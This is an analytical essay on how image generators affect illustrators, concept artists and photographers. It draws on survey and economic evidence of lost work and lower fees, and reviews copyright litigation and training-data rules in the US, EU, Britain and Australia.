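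Other surveys give lower figures for lost work. In a survey of 689 British comics creators, reported in The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*, 36% believed or knew they had lost work or income to AI. Publishers Weekly reports that 26% of illustrators in the Society of Authors, a British trade union, had seen commissions cancelled or redirected because of AI, and that 37% said their earnings had fallen. Together, the surveys make it likely that at least a quarter of British illustrators have lost some work to AI, and quite possibly nearer half.

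### Comparing image work with other work

Surveys rely on artists to judge why they lost a job. Economists try to avoid this with a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares work that image generators can do with work they can't, before and after the generators appeared. Suppose a freelance website carries 1,000 advertisements a month for graphic design before image generators arrive, and 750 afterwards. Over the same period, advertisements for jobs that AI can't do fall from 1,000 to 900 because the economy is weak. Design advertisements would presumably have fallen to 900 too, so AI accounts for the drop from 900 to 750, or about 17%.

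Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that generative AI reduced job advertisements for image creation on a freelance platform by 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Freelancers then faced more competition for the remaining jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modelling after the release of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic occupations lost jobs and earnings. Even highly rated freelancers were affected, so a strong portfolio may offer freelance illustrators less protection than they would hope.

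*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) reached a different result. Its basic equation shows how economists put the comparison into practice:

*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(*Treat*ᵢ × *Post*ₜ) + *u*ᵢ + *T*ₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the number of jobs on offer, in one part of the market (*i*) in one period (*t*). *Treat* equals 1 for image work and 0 for other work, and *Post* equals 1 after the generator's release. The terms *u* and *T* account for lasting differences between parts of the market and for changes that affect the whole market, and ε covers everything else. β₁ measures how much more image work changed than other work did. The paper's estimates for demand, supply and successful matches ranged from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 9%, and one was almost exactly zero. The paper suggests that image generators were not yet powerful or general enough to affect a wide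 range of jobs.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The second study dated the change from the release of the first publicly available generator, which few clients would have trusted with a paid job, while the other research also covers the better generators that soon followed. Even those are crude by 2026 standards, so the fall in the same kind of work is probably now larger than 17%. That figure shouldn't be applied to all commercial art, though, because clients often use freelance websites for quick, cheap jobs from people they have never met, which is different from what a publisher buys from an illustrator it has worked with for years.

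Stock images allow a cleaner comparison. In December 2022 a large marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them, but it excluded such pictures from some of its markets. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared the markets that admitted AI pictures with those that didn't. They found that AI pictures substituted for human ones, so artists working without AI supplied fewer pictures than they otherwise would have. The stock photographer is directly exposed to this competition, but the sums are small. If she lost a fifth of her 3,000 yearly downloads, she would earn $198 less a year at Adobe's lowest rate.

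This method can overstate displacement because artists can move between markets. If photographers move 100 pictures from a market open to AI to a protected one, the first loses 100 and the second gains 100. The comparison shows a gap of 200, although the photographers have produced as many pictures as before. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found this kind of movement on Pixiv, a Japanese website where illustrators post their work, much of it based on existing characters. Illustrators more exposed to AI began to avoid tags that were popular for AI pictures, and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Movement does not explain the whole change, however, because those who drew from franchises with many AI pictures, such as Pokémon, also cut their uploads by more than other illustrators did. These findings cover uploads rather than sales,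 and some of these illustrators may never have been paid for the drawings they stopped posting.

Studies of freelance websites and stock libraries reveal little about salaried artists, such as concept artists. The most relevant recent figures come from Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which found that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing it. But Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, and a rise over six months cannot show what would have happened without AI. The first count also came years after image generators reached the public, so both counts would miss any jobs already lost. Still, the rise is a reason to doubt that salaried creative jobs were collapsing in early 2026.

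### Lower fees and different jobs

AI can cost artists money even when they keep the commission. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 31% of respondents reported pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% reported shorter deadlines. A third of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey said clients or employers now expected work sooner, though 65% had seen no change.

The clearest evidence on prices comes from China. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied a leading platform for commissioned art after somebody leaked an image generator that was very good at anime. The leak came without warning and affected only the market for *tachie*, standing portraits of characters. Their price fell, but customers ordered so many more that total revenue rose.

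A market's revenue can rise without raising the pay of the artists who were already in it. Suppose the price of a portrait falls from £100 to £60 and orders double from 100 to 200, so that revenue rises from £10,000 to £12,000. An artist who still draws every portrait by hand, at the same speed, earns 40% less per day. To earn as much as before, she would have to finish five portraits in the time she used to spend on three, which she could probably do only by using a generator herself. And the extra £2,000 might go to newcomers who couldn't have sold a drawing before.

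Clients are also changing what they ask for. In the illustrators' survey, 62% had received AI-generated pictures as part of a client's brief or its *moodboard*, a collection of images that shows the look the client wants. Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, and *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among them. An illustrator given such a job still has work, but perhaps less of it. At a day rate of £350, a cover that takes two days to sketch and three to paint earns her £1,750, but only £1,050 if the client supplies a generated sketch. She also loses the part of the job where she decided what the picture would be.

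Concept artists spend most of their time coming up with designs. If a game's director can generate fifty versions of a castle in a morning, the studio may need fewer people to imagine castles and more to tidy up the chosen one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that pressure to use AI came mainly from employers in more formal workplaces, while freelancers' clients more often discouraged it, partly because of copyright concerns. Salaried artists may therefore keep their jobs and pay for some time while their work becomes less skilled, and a survey question about lost commissions would not measure that change.

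### Who gained

Buyers gained most clearly in Goldberg and Lam's study, because AI pictures increased the quality and variety of what the marketplace sold. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the two economists concluded that their findings do not support a ban, given the benefits to consumers. Goldberg also thought the results were relevant to lawsuits over AI training, since they suggest that a generator's output replaces the kind of picture it was trained on.

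The rise in orders on the Chinese platform suggests that many buyers of cheap pictures would have bought nothing at the old price. For the same reason, the number of generated pictures is a poor guide to the number of lost jobs. Doran cites an estimate that image generators produced about 15 billion pictures in a year and a half. If 1% of these had each replaced a day's illustration at £350, artists would have lost more than £52 billion, which is far more than they report losing. Nearly all of the pictures must have been experiments, jokes and images that nobody would have paid for.

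Some artists also gained. The 2025 review of AI and jobs notes that some freelancers did well by offering services to complement AI, and one illustrator in the Carnegie Mellon survey said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, who wanted something handmade. But in Envato's survey only one respondent in four reported any financial benefit from AI, far fewer than used it every day. Competition may explain the difference. A designer who can make a logo in an hour instead of a day can take on more clients, but once every designer can do the same, clients will expect to pay for only an hour's work.

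In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, 21 of the 30 people interviewed used generative AI, and 13 of those 21 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers. Use was most common in design and media, where 10 of 11 people used it. One graphic designer said a logo that once took three to five days now took AI fifteen minutes at most.

A cheap logo is also the sort of job the graduate might have started with. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research showing that, in work AI can readily do, such as writing and translation, demand fell most sharply for short-term jobs. If illustration follows the same pattern, established artists will keep many of their larger commissions while newcomers find it harder to get a first one. The joint report by British creators' organisations raises the same worry about entry-level and mid-level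 work, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. Any scheme that compensates artists for lost earnings would have no loss to measure for an illustrator who never gets a first commission.

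## The right to refuse AI training

To train an image generator on an illustrator's picture of a fox in a yellow raincoat, a developer has to copy it. The software downloads the file from a website, shrinks it to a standard size and stores it with a caption. Each step makes a copy, and the law reserves copying to the copyright owner. The illustrator can therefore complain about the download even if the finished model never produces anything like her fox.

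Whether she wins depends largely on where the developer made the copies. In the United States the developer will plead fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In the European Union it can rely on an exception for *text and data mining*, the use of software to analyse large numbers of works, unless she has opted out. Britain and Australia have no exception for commercial training, so a developer that copies her pictures there needs a licence. If it has neither a licence nor a defence, a court can order it to pay damages or stop copying, and the threat of either may persuade it to buy a licence.

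The US Copyright Act lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and more if the infringement was wilful. To qualify, the owner must normally have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the copying began, and British freelancers have had little reason to do so. If the illustrator had published her 300 pictures separately and registered them all in time, she could claim at least $225,000. Otherwise she would have to prove her losses or the developer's profits from the copying, and a court might start from a licence fee of perhaps £20.

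### Fair use and the first appeal

American judges weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, especially whether it is *transformative* (adds something new or serves a different end); the nature of the copied work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the market for it. Fair use is an issue in most of the more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, an American group that lobbies for copyright owners. As of 5 November 2026, the courts had still not settled whether AI training is fair use (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

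The first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters told the court that it had refused ROSS a licence and that ROSS then got the material through a contractor, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's summary of the arguments, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to compose questions for about 25,000 training memos. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes because the tool answered only with passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns.

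On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews how the court applied the four fair use factors. ROSS used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and the judges found this use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken only a small part of Westlaw, but that did not persuade them, partly because each headnote is a complete work. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", unlike necessity. It found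 market harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Artists can take some encouragement from this, because the developer lost even though its product never displayed what it had copied. An artist could argue by analogy that a developer who copies two billion pictures still copies each one whole. The point about ease may matter most. If a developer can build a generator from openly licensed pictures, as CommonCanvas suggests, it is harder for other developers to argue that they had to copy without permission. But the same model weakens artists' hopes of keeping generators off the market by refusing.

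But ROSS's system didn't generate text, and ROSS competed directly with the company whose text it had used. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling also doesn't bind the California courts, where artists have brought the main image cases. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it is a bad sign for the developers in those cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, calls it a disservice to fair use. The ruling may not be final even on headnotes, because ROSS has said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review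 it, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these suits.

### Market dilution

ROSS set out to replace Westlaw, whereas an image generator usually takes an illustrator's next job without replacing any picture she has already made. Artists therefore need a broader account of market harm. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco provided one in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, and Chhabria considered three ways this might have harmed the market for those books.

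People might read the books without paying if the model reproduced them, but the evidence was that Llama would repeat no more than about fifty words of any of them. The authors might also have lost the fees that Meta would have paid for training licences. Chhabria thought this argument circular, since Meta would owe a fee only if its use was not fair, which was what the court had to decide. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a critical commentary, notes that the trial judge in the ROSS case had been willing to count harm to a market for AI training data. Finally, people might use the model to produce so many competing books that the authors sold fewer copies of their own. Chhabria thought this harm, called market dilution, would often be enough for copyright owners to win.

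The thirteen authors nevertheless lost. They had barely argued the point and offered no evidence that their sales had suffered. Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general, and the decision bound only the parties. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes this ruling and one from the same week in *Bartz v. Anthropic* as limited to the facts before each court.

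Two days before Chhabria accepted the dilution argument, Judge William Alsup rejected it in *Bartz*, a case Anthropic later settled over its use of pirated books. Alsup compared training a model with teaching schoolchildren to write well. He reasoned that both may lead to an explosion of competing books, and that copyright does not exist to protect authors from competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

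Chhabria has the stronger argument, at least on the fourth factor. Under the statute, judges must consider the effect of the use on the potential market for the copyrighted work, and the harm doesn't have to come from a copy. A rule that treated teaching people and training a model alike would ignore the size of that effect, which judges are supposed to weigh. Alsup's worry is still serious, because if competition alone were enough, a successful illustrator could complain about every student who had learned from her. The two cases differ in scale, and a court would have to decide how large an effect is too large.

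Visual artists could bring much better evidence than the thirteen authors did. Goldberg and Lam found that generated pictures displaced human ones in an image marketplace, and other economists found a 17% fall in advertisements for image work on a freelance site. The artists would still have to show that unlicensed copying caused the losses. Suppose clients used to commission 100 covers a year and now commission 80, and that a generator trained only on permitted pictures would have reduced the number to 85. Unlicensed copying then accounts for five of the twenty lost covers, and the developer will argue that the other fifteen have nothing to do with copyright. The artists can prove less harm as generators trained only on permitted pictures improve.

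Before the ROSS appeal, Jahner (2026) observed in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the parties in the other big AI cases also disagree about how to judge market impact. That judgment depends partly on which of a model's outputs count. At a late October 2026 hearing in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

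Dilution is the closest copyright law comes to treating a lost livelihood as an injury. But the loss would only be evidence that the copying was unlawful, and any damages would go to the owners of the pictures the developer copied, whether or not they had lost work. If a graduate never got his first commission, that could help prove market harm in a case where he would receive no damages. A studio could collect damages for drawings made by a concept artist it had since laid off.

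### The image cases

The court has not yet decided whether training an image generator is fair use in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the case that matters most to commercial artists. Several artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023, and the video-generation company Runway was later added as a defendant. Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski are among the plaintiffs. Their copyright claims against all four companies are still pending. The judge will hear argument on 29 September 2027 about whether to decide the case without a trial and whether the plaintiffs may represent other artists as a class, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). That will be more than four and a half years after the artists sued, and the judge has set no trial date.

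Class status matters to someone like the freelance illustrator, who could never afford to bring such a case herself. If the court certified a class that included her, she could benefit from a victory without hiring a lawyer. If it refused, a victory would pay only the named plaintiffs, though it would also make developers more wary of using other creators' work without permission.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued Midjourney on their own behalf, accusing it of training on their films and shows and of producing pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an arrangement under which Midjourney must copy all the data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including captions, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. An individual artist would struggle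 to obtain a similar arrangement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) adds that the two sides will split the costs of transfer and storage.

Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports on a Ukrainian news site that the studios' lead lawyer has said they only want Midjourney to stop copying their work, and are not trying to stop AI technology or even close Midjourney's business. Midjourney wants to know whether the studios build image models for storyboards and early ideas, and whether they train them on unlicensed work. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some material on their use of AI but rejected the broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Concept artists are paid to draw storyboards and early ideas. Whatever these studios turn out to be doing, a studio can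 sue one generator for copying its characters while using another to replace the people who design them.

Photographers face a further difficulty because copyright does not protect a photographic "look", which is often what a client who wants a car on a clean white background is buying. EVOX Productions is suing several AI companies over about 104,000 of its car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), three of the defendants asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the claims, arguing that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late, and that the generated pictures copied only a look. The last argument concerns outputs, so it would not excuse the original copying.

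### The European opt-out

The European Union requires rightsholders to opt out rather than requiring companies to ask permission. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, even for profit, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Ashurst's legal commentary *AI and Copyright* notes that no standard method of opting out exists yet, which leaves both developers and rightsholders unsure of their legal position.

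An opt-out is easiest for someone who controls every place where a picture appears. The illustrator can add a machine-readable notice to her own website in a few minutes, but the fox is also on the publisher's site, on those of dozens of bookshops, and in photographs of the cover that readers have posted. If her notice covers only her own site, a developer can collect the fox elsewhere and say that nobody there had objected. A new notice also does not remove the fox from a model already trained on it.

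She also has to find out whether a developer ignored her. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, though rightsholders think this is inadequate, according to Ashurst. She can't learn from a summary that names the main websites whether the fox was among the pictures. The Act also requires developers who put models on the European market to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which, according to its preamble, should apply wherever they did the training. Europe can therefore restrict access to its market in response to copying that happened in Virginia, though nobody has yet shown how well this works for a single illustrator.

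The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 objected to the use of works without consent and endorsed collective licensing, but it did not change the law. Parliament cannot propose legislation and has to ask the European Commission to do so. The opt-out remains in force until the Commission acts and the member states agree.

### Britain: a strict rule and a foreign server

British law, as written, is stricter because its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies the fox in Britain to train a commercial generator therefore needs permission. Getty Images, the picture agency, relied on this rule when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain.

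Getty also argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the training pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks, because some early outputs carried something like its watermark. It later obtained permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies. A week after the judgment, by contrast, a Munich court ruled in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies. Even if British judges adopted that view, it would help only artists whose pictures a model can reproduce, and a model cannot reproduce most of the two billion training pictures.

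In December 2024 the British government proposed a rule close to the European one, with an exception for commercial training and an opt-out for rightsholders. After creators objected, the government backed away and now says it has no "preferred option", according to *No free pass for AI* by the Australian law firm Hamilton Locke. Campaigners can fairly count this as a success, because the proposal would have let developers train on any work whose rightsholder had not opted out, without asking permission. But the law remains as it was when Getty sued, and a developer can still avoid asking the illustrator by renting computers abroad.

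### Australia's promise

Australia's government has taken a stronger public position than Britain's. It ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception in October 2025, and on 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control of the price. "Anything less, is theft," he added. Hamilton Locke reports that legislation will follow in early 2027. Australian law already requires a licence for such use in most cases, so for now the government has promised to keep and clarify the existing rule.

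The Australian government has not decided how permission will work. According to Hamilton Locke, the attorney-general's consultation is considering voluntary licences, collective licences and a statutory licence. Under a statutory licence, the law would permit the use and somebody other than the artist would normally set the fee, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of control over the price. The government still has a practical reason to consider it. Anthropic, which wants to invest in Australia and has not asked for an exemption, says it cannot efficiently identify and license work from the many smaller rightsholders. If each artist must agree separately, a developer's easiest course is to deal with the big publishers and picture agencies and leave everyone else out.

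The other problem is that most developers train their models overseas, particularly in the United States, as Ashurst points out. Jessica Bell, of the Melbourne law firm Kalus Kenny Intelex, asks how Australia will enforce its rule against them and what will happen to models already trained on Australian work. She notes that the law may strengthen the companies that took the work first if it lets them keep those models and makes newcomers pay. Parliament could address both points by requiring developers to have licences for the work they train on before they sell a model in Australia. Parliament and Australian users, such as café owners, would then have to be willing to do without models whose developers refused.

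In December 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended monitoring licensing markets, foreign court rulings and creative incomes for three years before changing the law. It was right to include incomes, because Australia could have a thriving licensing market while its illustrators earned less every year.

### Whether refusal protects jobs

Refusal can protect a job if it keeps a competing product off the market. The best example so far is ROSS, which closed its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal. ROSS was easy to stop because it was a small start-up that needed one owner's text. Lawsuits have not stopped image generators. Midjourney released version 4 shortly before the artists sued in January 2023, and the studios are now examining the data for version 8.

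Illustrators would benefit if refusing AI training delayed image generators. British illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss typically lost between £2,500 and £5,000 in a year. A two-year delay would have saved such an illustrator £5,000 to £10,000, far more than anyone is likely to pay for her back catalogue, and given her time to find clients who care who draws their pictures. But all the serious developers would have to stop training on refused work at once, including those who train in countries that allow it.

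Refusal does little for an illustrator if it only makes training more expensive. Suppose a developer spends £1 billion on licences and its customers generate ten billion pictures. The licences add 10p to the cost of each picture. A cereal company that wants a cheerful fox can pay an illustrator £350 for a day's work or pay 10p more than before for a generated one. It would choose the illustrator only if the licence fee were thousands of times larger, or if the illustrator's fox were worth nearly £350 more to it than the generated one. The cost of licences might still deter small developers, leaving the market to companies with a billion pounds to spend.

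The argument for refusal is stronger if developers can't make good generators without the pictures of people who object. CommonCanvas matched Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model that few clients would now use for finished work, so it doesn't prove that permitted pictures are enough to match the best generators of 2026. Generators trained only on permitted pictures would perhaps fall short on contemporary illustration, where much of the best work is in copyright. Illustrators could then keep an advantage by refusing together. That advantage would shrink if owners of large libraries agreed to sell, as some have good reason to. Adobe has already trained its own generator, Firefly, largely on its stock collection. A developer could also legally commission a few hundred new pictures in a fashionable style and train on those.

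Many supporters of copyright want artists to be able to sell licences for AI training, rather than refuse it. Graeme Austin, in *AI companies want copyright exemptions*, argues that a licensing market is the best protection for creative people in New Zealand. He compares AI licences with the fees that shops and bars pay to play background music. If training is free, copyright owners are forced to subsidise AI firms, and nobody has a reason to build a licensing market because there is nothing to sell. He quotes Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey* as saying that if developers need copyrighted works as badly as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them.

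Developers often argue that getting permission for so much material would halt their work. Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential* rejects this, and companies have signed deals for books, news and music. Licensing appears harder when rights are spread among many small owners, as they are for most commercial art online. Ashurst reports that licensing the open web, with its hundreds of millions of sites, is commercially unfeasible in Australia because finding and paying everyone costs too much. Austin concedes that building a market is neither cheap nor easy. Collective licensing would lower the cost, but most artists would get a share of a tariff instead of a say over how their pictures are used.

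Austin is right that artists need a legal right before they can sell licences, and that an exemption for AI training would leave them with nothing to sell. But his comparison with background music is less reassuring than he suggests. A bar that plays a musician's recordings needs her to make more of them. A publisher that generates a cover no longer needs the illustrator, and the AI developer pays her, if at all, only for pictures she has already drawn. A licensing market protects the value of those pictures, but it depends on artists agreeing to license their work. Once enough of them agree, the generator competes with all artists, including those who refused.

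### What each artist gets

The freelance illustrator gets a real right to refuse training, but very little money from it. British law lets her refuse a developer that copies her pictures in Britain, and an opt-out gives her some protection in the EU. If the developer trained in America, she has to wait for the courts, which will not hear the main artists' case until September 2027. A favourable ruling might bring her a fee for her 300 pictures, or substantial damages for any she had registered in time. She can also keep the drawings she made for her dying father out of future models if she never puts them online, and that may matter more to her than the fee. She can still lose commissions to any generator whose developer found enough other pictures to train on.

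The **concept artist** gets nothing directly, because the right to refuse belongs to his studio. The studio may use it to keep his characters out of Midjourney, which could please him and might protect the game's profits and so his salary. But the studio can also train its own model on his drawings. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes it had refused to license to ROSS, and the editors who wrote them couldn't object on copyright grounds because they didn't own the copyright.

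The stock photographer, with 6,000 pictures, has the most work to withhold from AI training. But she sells through agencies, whose terms may already allow training. If she can refuse only by withdrawing her library, she gives up her royalties, and customers will find similar pictures elsewhere or generate them.

The graduate owns his student drawings and can refuse to let anyone train on them, but no developer has asked. To find clients, he will have to put a portfolio online, where software can collect it. He can attach an opt-out on the first day, which the illustrator could not do when she began. But the opt-out doesn't prevent a client from giving a small, cheap job to a generator that was not trained on his work.

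## Rules about AI output: ownership, style, likeness and labels

Governments can also regulate the pictures a generator produces, whatever its developer trained it on. Such rules could protect artists' jobs even from a model trained only on licensed work, which a right to refuse training cannot do.

### Who owns a generated picture

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a picture that software made without a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register one such picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The court pointed to parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for people, such as a term that runs for the author's life plus seventy years. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the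 case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). It could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

Thaler's machine made its picture on its own, whereas a publisher using Midjourney writes a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office decided in 2025 that prompts alone are not enough for copyright, which covers generated output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*).

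The U.S. Copyright Office reasons from older disputes between people. In a current lawsuit, its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a case in which a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not the drawings' author. By the same logic, a publisher that asks an illustrator for a fox in a yellow raincoat is not the picture's author, and sending the same request to an AI generator doesn't make it one.

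Jason Allen's lawsuit will test how far prompting counts as authorship. In 2022 he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, picked a result, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office says his prompts supplied ideas, while the training data and the initial noise mostly determined how the picture looked. Three law professors had told the Office that a detailed enough prompt should make its writer an author. Allen used 2022 software, and the Office has conceded that its answer could change if generators gave users more control. His case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

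Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had disclaimed the generated part, but he would have owned only his changes. The Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. The artist Kris Kashtanova, for example, drew a masked face with roses and had a generator turn it into a realistic picture. The registration covers what remains visible of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the lighting or the three-dimensional nose and lips that the software added. In a comic book with generated pictures, copyright covered the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures but not the pictures. A film with generated backgrounds can be copyrighted as a film, even if the backgrounds can't be.

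### Whether buyers will pay in order to own

Doctorow puts most of his hope in labour law, but he thinks this rule could help artists too. He argues that companies won't pay creative workers if they can avoid it, but a company that wants to sell a generated picture can't stop anyone else from selling it or giving it away. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly argues that Hollywood's writers could bargain with the studios partly because the law requires a human author. It warns that writers could face "total redundancy" if that requirement weakened.

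The argument works better for some buyers than for others. An editor who needs a picture for Thursday's newsletter has no use for it a week later, so she won't pay an illustrator £350 for a day's work just to stop strangers from reusing it. If she used to download stock pictures, her competitors could always download the same ones.

The owner of a new coffee brand cares more, because a logo is supposed to belong to one business. But trade mark law can stop competitors from using a confusingly similar logo, whether a person or an AI drew hers. Copyright would also help against people who print the logo on posters, and she might get some of that protection by paying a designer to spend a day reworking a generated version.

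A game studio has the most to lose. If a generator designed the hero, other companies might be free to copy the design onto toys and T-shirts, and the studio would have to rely on trade marks. It therefore has a good reason to pay an artist to draw the hero, but less reason to pay for a hundred background castles, which players will see only as part of a game the studio owns.

The rule also does little to preserve artists' role in deciding what to draw. The Office accepts the use of AI for brainstorming, as long as a person then makes the finished work. A studio can therefore use a generator to come up with ideas and still own whatever an artist adds when painting the chosen idea.

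Companies can also choose not to say how they made a picture. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because the picture had been in the national news. Someone who wants to copy a generated book cover usually can't tell that it is generated, and may have to pay heavy damages if they guess wrong. A company that knowingly hides the generated part from the Office risks losing its registration, but only if somebody finds out. The company may therefore get much of the benefit of ownership because others are unsure whether they can copy the picture.

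Some clients avoid AI for legal reasons. About a third of the artists Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon surveyed said clients or superiors discouraged AI, about a third said they encouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Clients who discouraged it typically worried about copyright, quality and reputation, and one designer mentioned confidentiality agreements. One illustrator said publishers strictly enforce a ban on AI, while advertisers are laxer.

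That contrast fits Doctorow's argument, since a publisher may sell a book for decades while an advertisement may run for only a few weeks. But publishers also have authors and readers who dislike AI, which could explain the contrast equally well. And a client who worries about "copyright" may fear that it won't own the picture or that somebody will sue over it. The survey doesn't separate these fears, so it can't show how many commissions depend on the ownership rule. A generator trained only on licensed pictures would relieve much of the fear of being sued but wouldn't help the client own the picture. The rule probably protects some work on characters and covers, but very few of the quick, cheap jobs that clients advertise on freelance websites.

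One commenter argued to the Office that denying copyright to generated work would hurt American artists by letting in large numbers of free foreign pictures. The danger seems minor, because anyone can generate a new picture for almost nothing and would save little by copying an old one. Granting copyright would remove a reason to hire people and give artists nothing in return. The Office rejected any new form of protection for generated work, partly because it feared that such work would crowd out human work.

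British buyers may not face this obstacle. When a computer generates a work with no human author, the 1988 Act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as its author. Parliament wrote this provision long before image generators existed, and it is unclear how it applies to a picture made from a prompt. But a British publisher can at least argue that it owns its generated fox.

### A right in a style

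Copyright leaves style unprotected so that artists can learn from one another, but buyers can use the same freedom to avoid hiring them. In 2025 a freelance artist accused Hachette Book Group of using AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his copyrighted artwork (Weld, 2025, *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*). A New York judge has since dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art (Law360, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*).

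A style right would let an artist object to an imitation without pointing to a particular picture it had copied. Parliament might define the right to cover any commercial picture that an ordinary viewer would take for her work. The illustrator could then stop a publisher from selling covers in her style, even if none of them showed a fox. But the right wouldn't help her when a client wanted a cheerful fox and didn't care whose style it was in.

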